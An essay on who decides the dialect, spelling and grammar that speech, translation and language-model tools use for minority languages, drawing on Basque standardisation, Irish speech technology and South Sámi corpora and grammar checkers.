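# Who sets the norms for AI systems that revive or preserve minority languages

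## Who sets the rules of a minority language, and where a model fixes them

A minority language is one that a small or politically weaker group speaks within a state, such as Basque in Spain and France or Romani across much of Europe. Many are Indigenous, and many are endangered because parents have stopped passing them on. Universities, companies and the communities themselves now build software that transcribes, speaks, translates or converses in these languages, often in the hope of keeping them in use. Someone has to decide which dialect the software uses, how it spells words and what it treats as a mistake. Schools and dictionaries settled most of these questions long ago for English and French, but they may still be open for a small language, in which case whoever builds the tool settles them, sometimes without noticing.

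A norm is a rule or expectation about which words, spellings, sounds or constructions are correct or appropriate. People can enforce a norm without official backing, for example by laughing at an outsider's vowels. A variety is any distinct form of a language, such as the dialect of one valley or the language of schoolbooks. A standard is a codified variety that schools, governments or publishers treat as correct. In *Versteasch du mi?*, a paper on generative AI and dialect, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) follow the sociolinguist Ana Deumert in distinguishing standards from other norms by their institutional enforcement. Most of the world's languages have no standard in this sense. Where one exists, a standards body such as an academy, council or board often maintains it by ruling on spelling, grammar and new words.

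New speakers learn a minority language at school or as adults, not at home. Lonergan, Saratxaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fotheidil* that new speakers' pronunciation and sentence structure in Irish can come close to English. Listeners disagree about whether these differences are mistakes or a new variety of Irish.

Authority over correct usage is also separate from control over data. An academy can rule on spelling without holding any recordings, and a community that owns every recording of its elders can still have no influence on the spelling a translator uses.

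### How Basque got a standard

Basque shows how people make a language standard openly. *Language standardisation* (2010), a history that the Basque organisation Garabide wrote for other small language communities, lists six dialects in an area of 270 by 200 kilometres. Authors had complained about the differences since the sixteenth century. Euskaltzaindia, the Basque language academy, began work in 1918 with a unified written language as one of its main goals, but made essentially no progress for fifty years, according to *The standardization of the Basque language* (Hualde and Zuazo, 2007). Even the founder of the Basque Nationalist Party had wanted a separate written variety for each province.

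In October 1968 the Basque academy met at the shrine of Arantzazu to consider a proposal by the linguist Koldo Mitxelena. He based the standard on the central dialect because it was the closest to all the others and the most used in speech and cultural life. Where the outlying dialects shared a form that differed from the central one, he chose theirs. He counted long-established loanwords as Basque, so for "church" he kept *eliza*, from Latin, over the purists' invention *txadon*. Mitxelena accepted that this would harm some dialects and saw no other option.

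The most bitter quarrel was over the letter *h*, which northern speakers pronounced and most others did not. Opponents complained that people would need a list to know where to write it, and some called it a Marxist symbol. Piarres Lafitte, an elderly priest who represented the northern writers, offered to give the letter up for the sake of unity. Mitxelena replied that giving way was for the strong. Euskaltzaindia's *Arantzazuko Agiria* (1971) contains the text the academicians agreed on, which is milder than the legend. As a first step, the academy would look favorably on *h* between vowels. It accepted the groundwork on noun endings and postponed decisions on verbs. It said that writers and teachers would carry out unification, with the academy as guide.

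Other objectors disliked the whole idea because they expected the dialects to die out, feared first- and second-class speakers, or thought a form designed by linguists would put ordinary people off reading. In 1970 a group of writers and academy members tried to reopen the decision. In 1973 the academy chose a standard set of auxiliary verb forms, again mostly central, and eleven publishers asked for a moratorium. They failed, partly because the biggest publishers had already accepted the rules. A survey of 431 publications found forms matching the new rules in 3.3% of books from 1967 and 65.4% of those from 1977. Of 196 writers interviewed, 61% used the standard, and only 4.6% wanted to return to the pre-1968 situation.

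Standard Basque let people from distant valleys talk to each other without switching to Spanish or French, and it gave schools, newspapers and public offices a form of the language to work in. But Garabide's account comes from the winning side, and the surveys covered people who wrote, taught or published in Basque and so needed a standard for their work. A western Bizkaian who says *barri* for "new" but has to write *berri* may see less benefit. Garabide advises other communities not to put standardisation to a referendum.

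Still, everyone in the quarrel knew that the academy had made the decision. It had members, minutes and a published text. Publishers could refuse to follow the academy, and it could adjust its position, as it did in 2004 when it accepted regional expressions in local publications.

### The tools and the usual measure

Speech recognition turns speech into text, and speech synthesis does the reverse. Machine translation turns text from one language into another. A language model, the system behind a chatbot, learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one piece at a time. All of these systems learn from a corpus, a collection of text or recordings.

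People who build AI for a small language usually start with a model that someone else trained on many languages. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a case from South Tyrol, an Italian province where most people speak German dialects. Ducceschi and Franzini fine-tuned OpenAI's transcription model Whisper on the local speech and cut its word error rate from 56% to 12%.

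Word error rate compares a recogniser's output with a reference transcript that a person has written. Count the words the system replaced (S), dropped (D) and wrongly inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The formula accepts only one transcript as correct, so it favours the variety that transcript is written in. Suppose a Bizkaian speaker says *etxe barri*, "new house", and the recogniser writes exactly that. If the reference transcript has the standard *etxe berri*, one of the two words counts as an error and the score is 50%.

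### Where a builder fixes a norm

According to *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022), people who build speech technology manage language, intentionally or not, and are arbiters of language policy for their users. Builders who ignore variation still set policy, because their tool then favours whichever variety was already dominant. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) look for such policies in training data, metrics, the statistical expectations inside a model, and deployment. Builders make these decisions at seven steps over the life of a tool.

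| Step | Norm it fixes | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Language code or label | What counts as one language, and where it ends | The keepers of the code list, then the engineer who picks a code |
| Recordings and texts | Which sounds and words are ordinary | Whoever collects the data, or whoever happened to publish some |
| Transcription and spelling convention | How to write down what people say | The project's leaders, sometimes following a standards body |
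| Filter for "bad" text or audio | What is good enough to learn from | An engineer, through a threshold or an automatic checker |
| People who rate outputs | What sounds right or appropriate | The developer, by choosing the raters |
| Reference answers in the test | Which answer is correct | The makers of the test |
| Release and correction | Which form the public meets, and which complaints lead to a change | The owner of the system |

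Most projects label languages with ISO 639-3, an international list of three-letter codes. About 300,000 people use South Tyrolean German every day, but it has no code and is grouped under "Bavarian", which has some 15 million speakers. Platzgummer and colleagues observe that this makes it hard even to measure how well a model handles it. Meta's engineers used the code list as their working definition of a language in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. They acknowledged that speakers do not always see their languages that way, and made exceptions by keeping two varieties of Romansh apart and using community-supported names for Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps.

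Coarser handling of language labels is common. For *CommonLID* (2026), a test of software that identifies the language of web text, the researchers cut every label at the first hyphen or underscore, which removes regional tags, and discarded entries that did not correspond to exactly one ISO language. They knew this could miss valid matches but judged it infeasible to sort so many labelling schemes by hand. Labels can also be broader than the data they describe. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) reports that the Cape Verdean Creole portion of FLEURS, a collection of recordings in many languages, contains only the variety of the southern islands. The dataset's description does not mention this limit.

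**Recordings and texts.** Irish has three main dialects, those of Ulster, Connacht and Munster. In *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)*, Lane (2026) built a synthetic voice from 12,311 clips that volunteers had recorded for Common Voice, an open collection. By Lane's automatic analysis, 8,451 of the clips leaned towards Munster and 229 towards Ulster. The voice therefore favoured Munster because of who had volunteered, not because anyone had chosen that dialect. On test sentences that distinguish the dialects, 86% of its clips were closest to Munster pronunciation and 5% to Ulster. Lane tried several ways of steering the voice towards a minority dialect, but none worked.

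ABAIR, the Irish speech-technology programme at Trinity College Dublin, collected its recordings more deliberately. Its team recorded five first-language speakers for its synthetic voices and, for a larger speech-recognition collection, matched the prompts to each dialect and noted the speakers' linguistic background, according to *Low-resource speech recognition and dialect identification of Irish in a multi-task framework* (2024). This approach takes money and time, and it also brings the builder into direct contact with the speakers. Their free, prior and informed consent (agreement before the project begins, from people who understand it and may refuse) is a separate matter from the dialect they speak.

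Training text has the same effect as training audio. A model assigns higher probability to wording that was common in its training data. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone in Nairobi who mixes Swahili and English in one sentence may therefore get a lower confidence score than someone who does not.

A transcriber who hears a dialect word has to decide how to spell it. Project guidelines often call for the standard spelling, and some also call for removing politeness markers as noise. Where there is no agreed standard, the developer has to pick one. Northern Kurdish uses a Latin-based alphabet and Central Kurdish an Arabic-based script, so a developer who wants one "Kurdish" system has to make a political choice before training starts. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) adds that technologists tend to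 treat writing as the default form of language, while in many communities speech comes first and some languages have no written form.

Builders discard material that looks faulty, and automatic scoring can mark dialect as faulty. The clearest figures come from Lane's project, which trained a pronunciation scorer on the dialect-tagged entries in Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. When speakers were compared with a single dictionary pronunciation, the scorer marked 61% of sounds as wrong for native speakers from the Gaeltacht, the Irish-speaking districts, and 23% for speakers without that label. Using those scores to clean a corpus would have removed the people most Irish learners are trying to imitate. Lane concluded that any such filter must compare speakers with the pronunciation of their own dialect. Even so, when Lane used the scorer to help pick the best of the voice's own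 output for another round of training, the voice became easier to understand and the Munster share rose from 86% to 89%.

Developers often ask raters to judge outputs and then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Who the raters are matters as much as what they think. Cunningham and colleagues propose a minimum panel for auditing recognisers, with fluent evaluators from the community for each variety, a local expert where the stakes are high, and one technical evaluator. Community evaluators would settle disagreements and write down their reasons. The proposal is untested. It also leaves open who within the community decides, and Platzgummer and colleagues warn that a faction can police "authentic" speech as strictly as any outsider. Lane had no native listeners and so does not claim that the voice sounds natural or true to any dialect.

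**The reference answers.** Test sets reflect every earlier choice, and systems are then scored against them. Lonergan and colleagues judge that the Irish portion of FLEURS, a public test set, appears to consist of machine-translated English read mostly by non-native speakers. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 44.5% on it and 10.9% on a test set of their own recordings. Some of that gap comes from unfamiliar material and foreign names. But a company that saw only the FLEURS result would conclude that the system barely works, and might tune it towards an Irish that few native speakers would recognise.

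**Release and correction.** When Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024, it explained that many languages have no single "right" variety and that it gave priority to the most commonly used ones. Its Romani output is closest to Southern Vlax, a variety common online, with elements of others mixed in. The Spanish Roma organisation Fundación Secretariado Gitano tried it and found errors in everyday words, but could only hope for corrections and point out that users can send comments (*Google Translate includes the Romani language in its latest expansion*). Users of Fotheidil, ABAIR's free transcription website for Irish, can correct the transcripts directly, and the team plans to add the corrections to the training data.

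### Recognising many varieties, producing one

A tool that recognises a language can accept many varieties at once, but one that writes or speaks it has to choose a variety for each sentence it produces. A recogniser can learn that several pronunciations correspond to the same written word, and adding another doesn't make it work less well for speakers of the first. A synthetic voice has to pronounce the word one way. Offering several voices helps, but each still speaks one way at a time, and one of them has to be the default.

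Fotheidil uses a single recogniser for all three Irish dialects and new speakers, while ABAIR built separate synthetic voices for the three dialects. The recogniser's word error rates are 12.7% for Ulster, 11.6% for Connacht, 8.8% for Munster and 10.4% for non-native speakers.

A system can accept a dialect and still serve its speakers less well than others. *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (2023) reports that an earlier ABAIR recogniser favoured Munster even after the team had taken care to balance the dialects in its training and test data. Narrowing this gap need not make recognition worse for Munster speakers. When Lonergan and colleagues added 3,230 hours of untranscribed Irish-language radio to the training, using the system's own transcripts as labels, the error rate fell from 18.5% to 15.3% for Ulster speakers and from 10.8% to 10.2% for Munster speakers.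 A default voice, however, has to use one dialect, so choosing Ulster Irish means leaving out Munster Irish.

Speech recognisers produce text, so they also involve a choice of which variety to write. The fine-tuned South Tyrolean system takes in dialect and writes standard German, which may be what viewers want in subtitles. A researcher who co-wrote *Versteasch du mi?*, and who speaks and studies the dialect, would like automatic transcripts in the dialect itself and knows of no systematic work on tools that write or speak it.

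## Arguments over who may say what is correct

Several groups can claim the right to choose which form of a minority language a tool writes. They include elders and other first-language speakers, new speakers, dialect communities that would each prefer their own way of talking, and a standards body if the language has one. The tool's builder also has a claim, since someone has to answer for what the tool does. These groups can disagree over details as small as how to say "I have red trousers".

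### Red trousers in South Sámi

South Sámi, an Indigenous language of central Norway and Sweden, has perhaps 500 speakers, and all the adults among them also speak Norwegian or Swedish. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show how training on scarce text can go wrong. Wiechetek and colleagues build language tools at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, and one of them is a native speaker. They explain that to say "I have red trousers", idiomatic South Sámi puts the owner in the genitive, the possessive case, and adds "to be", which literally gives "mine are red trousers". Many people instead copy the Norwegian or Swedish sentence word for word, using the verb *utnedh*, "to own". *The Ethical Question* marks this as an error and says that the language community does not want such constructions.

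Other linguists' work makes it less clear that there is an error. The handbook chapter *South Saami* (Ylikoski 2022) treats the genitive construction and the verb *utnedh* as equivalents, so "Aanna has a new teacher" can be said with either. In *‘Sein’ und ‘haben’ im Lulesaami*, Siegl (2024) writes that South Sámi prefers the verb, and that one collection of stories from the Swedish side does not contain the genitive construction. He accepts that the genitive construction is old and that *utnedh*, which once meant "hold" or "use", came to mean "have" under Scandinavian influence. But storytellers were already using the verb this way decades before the modern spelling existed.

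Word order matters too. The sentence that Wiechetek and colleagues reject has its verb in the middle, as in Norwegian. South Sámi normally puts the verb last, as Ylikoski's example with *utnedh* does. He also quotes a sentence from a 1946 grammar, "Married women wear black caps", which has the same verb at the end. There are therefore three possible ways to write the sentence about trousers.

| Version | Sentence | Word for word |
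|---|---|---|
| Genitive | *Mov leah rööpses måvhkah* | of-me are red trousers |
| Norwegian-order | *Manne åtnam rööpses måvhkah* | I have red trousers |
| Verb-last | *Manne rööpses måvhkah åtnam* | I red trousers have |

### The standards body

South Sámi got its written standard in 1978, when authorities in Norway and Sweden adopted a proposal from the Sámi Language Council. A standards body called Gïelegaaltije now backs it.

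The arguments for letting this body decide mostly concern learners. In *How to Create Treebanks without Human Annotators*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and Kappfjell (2025) argue that South Sámi needs a clear standard to survive, because learners who are unsure of the right form lose confidence and fall back on the majority language. Children get only a few hours of teaching a week, and their teachers tend to cover the parts of the grammar that the books describe well. The language is also official in several municipalities, which need letters and forms that everyone can read. A shared standard met the same needs for Basque.

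A corpus cannot replace the standards body's rulings. The South Sámi corpus has about two million words, many of its texts are translations, and most of its writers learned the language at school in a few hours a week. A model trained on these texts will reproduce their most common forms, whatever the standards body has decided. Wiechetek and colleagues give the example of a 2009 decision on how to express negation.

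A model that deferred to Gïelegaaltije would presumably write the genitive version, which the main grammars feature prominently. But Wiechetek and colleagues cite no ruling on possession, and in 2025 they acknowledged that Gïelegaaltije has not explicitly standardised every part of the grammar. Their grammar checker corrects the owner's case when a writer has already chosen "to be", but none of the rules they list replaces *utnedh*. So the model would be following a grammar book, or its builder's reading of one, and a writer who disagreed would have no ruling to look up and dispute.

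Enforcing a standard can also mean correcting nearly everyone. *A South Sámi Grammar Checker for Stopping Language Change* (Wiechetek and Kappfjell, 2023) describes GramDivvun, a free checker for Word and Google Docs. In older grammars, many adjectives take one form before a noun and another after "is". Wiechetek and Kappfjell cite a study that found the two forms identical in 98.4% of cases in modern texts, and they call this newer system very stable and consistent. Their checker still corrects writers who mix up the old forms, because the community wishes to keep them. The evidence for that wish comes from professional meetings of teachers and translators and from Kappfjell, who belongs to the community. In tests, about a quarter of the checker's corrections were wrong, a high rate for a tool whose users may not know enough to overrule it.

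### Elders and first-language speakers

Wiechetek and colleagues place authority with elders who are native speakers when the grammars don't cover a question, and with good reason. A translator of a South Sámi children's book followed the Norwegian phrasing and described someone coming *oksen tjïrrh*, "through the door". In South Sámi this means that the person crashes through the door. The ordinary expression uses the word for "door frame". Someone who grew up with the language would notice the mistake, but a spelling checker would not, because every word is spelled correctly. A model trained on enough such translations would learn to repeat the mistake.

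Fluent speakers can also judge whether an answer is appropriate. In October 2023 Wiechetek and colleagues asked ChatGPT in English where the South Sámi area is, and it named regions of Norway and Sweden. They would want an answer in South Sámi to describe the reindeer-herding communities, families and dialects, because a South Sámi reader is unlikely to need the names of the regions.

Deferring to elders still requires choosing which elders to follow. Siegl quotes a storyteller from the Swedish side who said of someone that "he had a big sack on his back", using the verb *utnedh* ("have"). A model that followed the storytellers in that collection would use this verb, probably at the end of the sentence, whereas the native speaker on Wiechetek's team would lead it to write the genitive version. Nobody can settle the choice by looking for an elder whose speech shows no Scandinavian influence,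 because South Sámi speakers have been bilingual for generations.

Unwritten rules are also hard on learners, who discover them by breaking them in front of someone. In Lule Sámi, a neighbouring language, older speakers often have a clear sense of what is right even where no written norm exists, and fear of criticism can put learners off using the language. *Supporting Language Users* (Mikkelsen and Wiechetek, 2023) describes a Lule Sámi grammar checker, which corrects writers in private and was built partly to give them more confidence.

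Another problem, according to Wiechetek and Kappfjell, is that the experts die. South Sámi pupils in the 1980s had teachers such as Anna Jacobsen and Ella Holm Bull, who gave them clear expectations of correct language. Without that kind of feedback, they say, people "keep quiet" and do not dare to write. This is a reason to record what elders know while they can still explain it, but a builder would still have to decide what to do when elders' answers differ.

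### Everyone who uses the language now

Only about one in ten South Sámi speakers writes the language, and most of the writers in the corpus learned it at school. The future of South Sámi, if it has one, will depend largely on people like them, and they have reason to object when others treat the way they write as damage.

Change in a language is not always loss. North Sámi used to mark possession mainly with an ending on the noun, so that "their books" was a single word, but writers are replacing the ending with a separate word. *Inalienability in North Saami* (Antonsen and Janda, 2021) argues from 9.5 million words of text that this change, which looks like simplification under pressure from the majority languages, is creating a new grammatical distinction between things one can part with and things one cannot, such as relatives or parts of the body. A grammar checker that restored the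 old ending everywhere would have suppressed the new distinction along with the errors.

A model that followed current users would write what they most often write, and Wiechetek and colleagues expect constructions like the Norwegian-order version to be the most common. *Predicative possession in South Saami* (Inaba and Blokland 2019) sets out grammatical and semantic factors that determine which construction speakers choose, so a model that imitated real usage more closely might use the genitive in some sentences and the verb in others.

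Counting usage is a problem because, in so small a language, usage partly reflects how little teaching people had. Someone who writes the Norwegian-order version may never have met the alternatives, so it seems odd to treat that sentence as evidence against them. The counts would also soon include machine output. If people publish what a model writes, the next model learns from it, and in a corpus of two million words, generated text would quickly outweigh human text. It would be fairer to show new speakers all three versions, explain where each comes from, and ask which one they want to use.

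### Each dialect community for itself

Linguists usually divide South Sámi into two or three dialects. Kappfjell and Wiechetek's checker, GramDivvun, shows why speakers of one dialect might not want to leave decisions to speakers of the others. The written norm for "I was not" is *im lim*. Southern speakers have another form, *eedtjem lih*, which Kappfjell says is common in speech. She and Wiechetek expect it to appear more in writing as people publish more. The form is neither a beginner's mistake nor a copy of Norwegian, where "not" is a single word that never changes. GramDivvun's makers built it to protect the language's richness, but its two rules for correcting this type of negation remove some of that richness.

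If each community decided for itself, the genitive version might prevail on the Norwegian side and the verb-last version on the Swedish side. This guess rests on one story collection, and Ylikoski notes that nobody has thoroughly studied regional differences between the two constructions. The dialects have also become hard to separate. Groups of reindeer herders moved during the twentieth century, and the southernmost settlement does not speak the southernmost dialect. Many modern speakers take much of their language from the written standard. If only a tenth of 500 people write, the dialects have about fifty writers between them, so I doubt separate schoolbooks, let alone separate models, would last long.

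Having few speakers is a weaker excuse in the case of Kurdish, which has more than 40 million. Platzgummer and colleagues count about 200 hours of recorded speech for Central Kurdish and 10 for Southern Kurdish. They fear that developers will adapt Central Kurdish tools for Southern speakers, some of whom might then switch to Central Kurdish online, and others to Persian or Arabic. This is a prediction, and they offer no data on speakers switching. Still, a tool built for a neighbouring standard can give speakers of a dialect a reason to stop writing it, even if the tool appears to support the dialect.

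### The builder

The builder has to choose something before anyone complains, and is the one who can test and repair the result. Users who dislike the choice can leave. A builder might even let each user choose. Platzgummer and colleagues cite the sociolinguist Helen Kelly-Holmes, who describes the internet's present period as one of mass linguistic customisation. A chatbot could ask a South Sámi user which version of the trousers sentence they prefer and remember the answer. The default would still matter, because many people never change a setting and a beginner doesn't know what to ask for. If the default came from web text, it would probably be the Norwegian-order version, but if a school authority were paying, it might well be the genitive.

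Five hundred people have little power as customers, and they depend on the builder to notice mistakes. Most people who build models for small languages do not speak them. Wiechetek and colleagues ran a newspaper article through a University of Tartu translator that covers South Sámi. The article described campaigners who had blocked a road in Oslo because of two wind farms that violated human rights. In the South Sámi text, which would have looked fluent to an engineer who did not know the language, the Norwegian government seemed to be accusing others of the violation.

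Some builders do answer to the people whose language they work with. The UiT group began about twenty years ago as an initiative of the Sámi Parliament, the elected assembly of the Sámi in Norway, and its members call their work "self-determination in practice". This gives the group a much better claim to set norms than a distant company has. But the same group labels constructions as errors, builds the tools that correct people's grammar, and publishes much of the evidence that the community agrees. Some overlap between these roles is probably unavoidable in a community this size, but it makes it more important to say which corrections follow a ruling of the standards body and which follow the team's own judgement.

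### Do models just repeat the old standards?

All five claims depend on the assumption that a correct form exists. Many sociolinguists distrust that assumption. They use "standard language ideology" for the belief that one uniform variety of a language is better than other ways of speaking it. Platzgummer and colleagues apply this criticism to language models, drawing on Britta Schneider's 2024 work and a 2025 paper by Bettina Migge and Schneider.

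The argument predates computers. Nation-states and colonial governments chose particular varieties and spread them through compulsory schooling. Mass literacy then produced huge amounts of fairly uniform text, which is easy to model statistically because the next word is simpler to predict when millions of people have learned to write the same way. A language model trained on this text answers serious questions in the standard variety, since textbooks and academic papers use it, and readers come to associate that variety even more closely with serious thought. Some of what they read will end up in the next model's training data.

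Tokenization adds another bias. Before a model processes a text, it splits it into tokens, word pieces that were frequent in the training data. One widely used model splits the English word "tokenization" into two sensible pieces, but it splits the Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into five that don't correspond to the parts of the word. Many companies charge by the token. Platzgummer and colleagues report that most languages cost two to three times as much as English and that Odia, a language of eastern India, costs more than fifteen times as much. Unpredictable dialect spellings split into even more pieces, so the model has less information to work with and reaches its input limit sooner.

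I find the history persuasive, and the token prices are hard to dispute, but South Sámi does not quite fit the conclusion. According to the critique, models can be expected to strengthen the standard at the expense of everything else. Wiechetek and colleagues complain of almost the opposite. They say there is so little standard South Sámi text, and so much that departs from the standard, that a model would weaken it. The model would instead strengthen the influence of Norwegian and Swedish, whose sentence patterns appear in text written with South Sámi words. Dropping the South Sámi standard would not remove this influence, because the larger languages would still affect the training data and bilingual writers, with less to limit their effect.

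Platzgummer and colleagues are unsure how models will affect variation within a language. People tend to endorse a standard more widely than they use it. If informal writing becomes common enough in the training data, models could reinforce it.

### Authority and authenticity

*Standardizing Minority Languages*, a 2017 collection edited by James Costa, Haley De Korne and Pia Lane, deals with a tension that every minority standard faces. Linguistic forms can get their legitimacy from two ideals, which the anthropologist Susan Gal calls anonymity and authenticity. An anonymous form belongs to nobody in particular, so anyone may use it, for instance on a tax form, while an authentic one belongs to a particular people and place. English can rely mostly on anonymity, but a minority standard needs both, because officials and strangers have to be able to use it and speakers have to recognise it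 as theirs. The more it suits officials and strangers, the more likely someone is to complain that older speakers never talked that way.

The trousers example shows that authenticity is hard to define, because it can be judged by the structure of the language or by what its speakers said. Wiechetek and colleagues favour the genitive version because it is distinctively South Sámi and the other looks like a translation. Someone from the Swedish side could answer that old storytellers said "have", and that what they said is authentic by definition.

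Even collections of old stories are not a safe guide to how elders spoke. In 2009 two editors republished 21 Lule Sámi texts that the scholar Just Qvigstad had collected between 1885 and 1926. Lule Sámi can express possession with its own "have" verb, *adnet*, or with a construction in which the thing owned is "at" its owner. Siegl compared the two books and found that Qvigstad's narrators had used the verb 19 times and the alternative three times. In the new edition the alternative dominates, as it does in Lule Sámi today, and only five examples of the verb remain. The editors did not mention the change. Siegl does not dispute the grammar of their sentences, and he supports putting old texts into modern spelling, but he argues that the book now represents the language of the twenty-first century. A builder who wanted a model to learn from the elders might reasonably choose a book like this,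 but would be teaching it the current norm under the elders' names.

### Steven Bird and languages as data

Steven Bird, a computational linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, objects to collecting languages in order to process them. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) he criticises the habit of treating Indigenous languages as data that is free to take. Linguists have often described their work as saving a language by recording its words and grammar before they disappear, and engineers took on this attitude when they took over the recordings. Bird thinks the practice does harm partly by weakening local authority. When outsiders extract a language and process it elsewhere, they bypass the local people whose knowledge it is. Those people have usually lost authority to outsiders before, and that loss helped endanger the language.

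His later papers question which languages need these tools. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), he points out that most of the world's languages are oral and local, and that their speakers use another language, a contact language, with outsiders. He thinks speech recognition and machine translation should be built for contact languages, and that work on local languages should start from relationships with the community and its members' goals.

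On this view the question of what a model should write about the trousers may have no good answer. The better response to a learner might be the name of someone to ask. That is an attractive idea where such a person lives down the road. South Sámi settlements lie as much as 400 kilometres apart, and people need the language for schoolwork and official letters as well as for conversation. The communities that Wiechetek and colleagues work with also want machine translation and text generation, and put them high on their wish lists. Bird's argument is strongest for languages that nobody writes, and South Sámi has had a standard spelling for nearly fifty years. He is still right that a model can draw learners away from the people who know the language best, and a wish list does not settle who should be in charge of the result. (Whether a community may keep its language out of a model altogether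 is a question about control of data.)

One reply to Bird is to build the tools but leave judgements about the output to a community panel like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose for speech recognisers. Such a panel would have caught the Oslo translation quickly. On the trousers, its members might just have the same argument among themselves. A panel of South Sámi teachers and translators would be well qualified, and would probably vote for the genitive. But their jobs involve correcting others, and the language policing that Platzgummer and colleagues warn about is a real risk.

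Software makes such policing harder to resist. Opponents of the Basque academy's spelling knew whom to attack, but a red line under a word does not show who decided it was wrong, or how. GramDivvun could at least label *eedtjem lih* as a regional form that the school standard does not use, and let a southern writer decide whether to keep it. A community panel could likewise publish its rulings, along with any dissenting votes. These steps would not settle the disagreement, but they would let learners see that it exists.

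### Roche's objection

Gerald Roche, who teaches politics at La Trobe University in Melbourne, considers most of this debate a distraction in *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024). He did research in four villages on the northeastern Tibetan Plateau, where about 8,000 Tibetans speak a distinct language called Manegacha. He argues that AI will make hardly any difference to the thousands of communities under pressure to adopt a dominant language, because it does not address the causes of that pressure.

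The first cause Roche names is economic. The Chinese state has chosen not to pay for schools, books or street signs in Manegacha, so it will not pay for AI either. The second is contempt. Tibetans face discrimination from the Han majority, and Manegacha speakers also face it from other Tibetans. Third, Manegacha speakers have no political means of changing this, because China severely restricts civil society. Roche adds that the companies that control AI are themselves undemocratic and exist to make a profit.

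This is hard to fault as an account of Manegacha, but it goes too far as a forecast for thousands of communities. The Sámi in Norway have an elected parliament, and South Sámi has official status and some schooling. Tools can be useful under those conditions. Wiechetek and Kappfjell cite a 2019 study in which South Sámi users relied on language technology far more than North Sámi users did, perhaps because they have fewer people to ask. That is evidence of use but does not prove that the language is recovering. The state also does not always have to pay for everything. The South Tyrolean transcription project began with a demand from within the community and built on OpenAI's Whisper.

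A defender of Roche could fairly reply that these examples support his argument. The Sámi Parliament predates the tools, and South Tyrol has had autonomy arrangements since 1972. Once people have won some power over their own schools and offices, software can help them use it, but in none of these examples did they win that power through software.

The question of norms remains despite Roche's argument, because companies build tools for the larger languages around a small one whether or not the small language's speakers have any say. Google added Tibetan to its translation service in 2024. Manegacha speakers got nothing they could use in their own language, and they may now have another reason to write in Tibetan, the language of neighbours who look down on them.

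## Audits of the text that models learn from

A model learns a language from whatever text exists when a developer collects it, even if people have argued for decades about who sets the language's norms. In a small language, a few dozen people or one enthusiastic outsider may have written most of that text. In *Normative language work in the age of machine learning*, Trosterud (2021), a linguist who works with Wiechetek in Tromsø, points out that building spelling and grammar tools this way relies on a hidden assumption that the writers used the language correctly. Trosterud thinks such tools can still help in the largest languages, but in Indigenous languages the written norm is too weakly established to be inferred from the texts.

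### Two million words of South Sámi

The South Sámi corpus has two million words, mostly by school-taught writers, while 2.7 billion words are available for Icelandic. Each of the 500 South Sámi speakers would have to write 5.4 million words to match that. In 2024, Wiechetek and colleagues knew of no usable large language model built on less text than Icelandic had.

They also give two counts of how much of the Sámi text is misspelled. One is from a 2014 survey of individual words, and the other is a newer count of sentences that contain at least one string of letters that is not a word in the language.

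| Language | Misspelled words (2014 survey) | Sentences with a non-word (newer count) |
|---|---|---|
| South Sámi | 9.02% | 13.4% |
| Lule Sámi | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| North Sámi | not given | 9.4% |
| Inari Sámi | not given | 5.0% |
| Icelandic | 0.65% | not given |

The two South Sámi figures are hard to reconcile. The corpus has about 300,000 sentences, which average under seven words each. If 9% of words were misspelled at random, nearly half of the sentences would contain a mistake, rather than 13.4%. Mistakes may be concentrated in the work of weaker writers, and the newer count misses any misspelling that produces another real word. The survey may also have used different texts. Still, South Sámi has a higher error rate than Lule Sámi by both measures, and a gap as wide as the one with Icelandic is unlikely to disappear under a different method.

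These counts treat departures from the written standard as misspellings, but some departures have innocent causes. The South Sámi standard uses the letters *ö* and *æ*. Swedish has *ö* but uses *ä* instead of *æ*, and Norwegian has *æ* but uses *ø* instead of *ö*, so writers in each country grow up with only one of the two standard letters. A count that treats *ä* and *ø* as errors therefore partly measures which country the writer went to school in.

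Spelling errors are also the easiest to fix. In one children's book, a highly qualified translator wrote that a character "comes walking with big steps", using an adjective and a noun as a Scandinavian writer would, where South Sámi has a single adverb, *voepsijeslaakan*. Every word is spelled correctly, so neither count would include the error. Linguists who checked 33,222 words and punctuation marks of South Sámi by hand, marking grammatical errors as well as misspellings, found 12,681 errors. Those passages come partly from earlier work on common mistakes, so the rate may not hold for the whole corpus, but it suggests how much a spelling checker misses.

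The text that is easiest to collect may also be the least typical. When the Tromsø group assembled its Sámi collection, the documents that required no agreement with a publisher came mainly from governments and the Sámi Parliament, and most were translations. Newspapers and books took years of negotiation, and the copyrighted texts sit in a closed part of the collection. A company that scrapes the web will therefore tend to get official prose that began in Norwegian or Swedish. (Speech developers face a similar imbalance when their main source is recorded Bible readings.)

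A language with few speakers can still have good text. *The Inari Saami Wikipedia* describes a community in northern Finland with 400 to 450 speakers, possibly fewer than South Sámi has, and one of the most successful language revivals in the world. The community ran language nests, preschools where staff speak only the minority language, and taught the language to key members of the middle generation. Inari Sámi has a corpus of 3.16 million words and the lowest share of sentences with non-words among the four Sámi languages. One comparison cannot prove that the teaching caused this result. But if South Sámi speakers published as much per head as Inari Sámi speakers, their corpus would grow to about five million words.

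### Wikipedia

Wikipedia matters more to small languages than to English because it is often the largest free text they have. Wiechetek and colleagues call it "the staple food of language models". They cite a 2021 survey by Trosterud, which found that only seven of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages from in and around the Arctic had native speakers among their authors.

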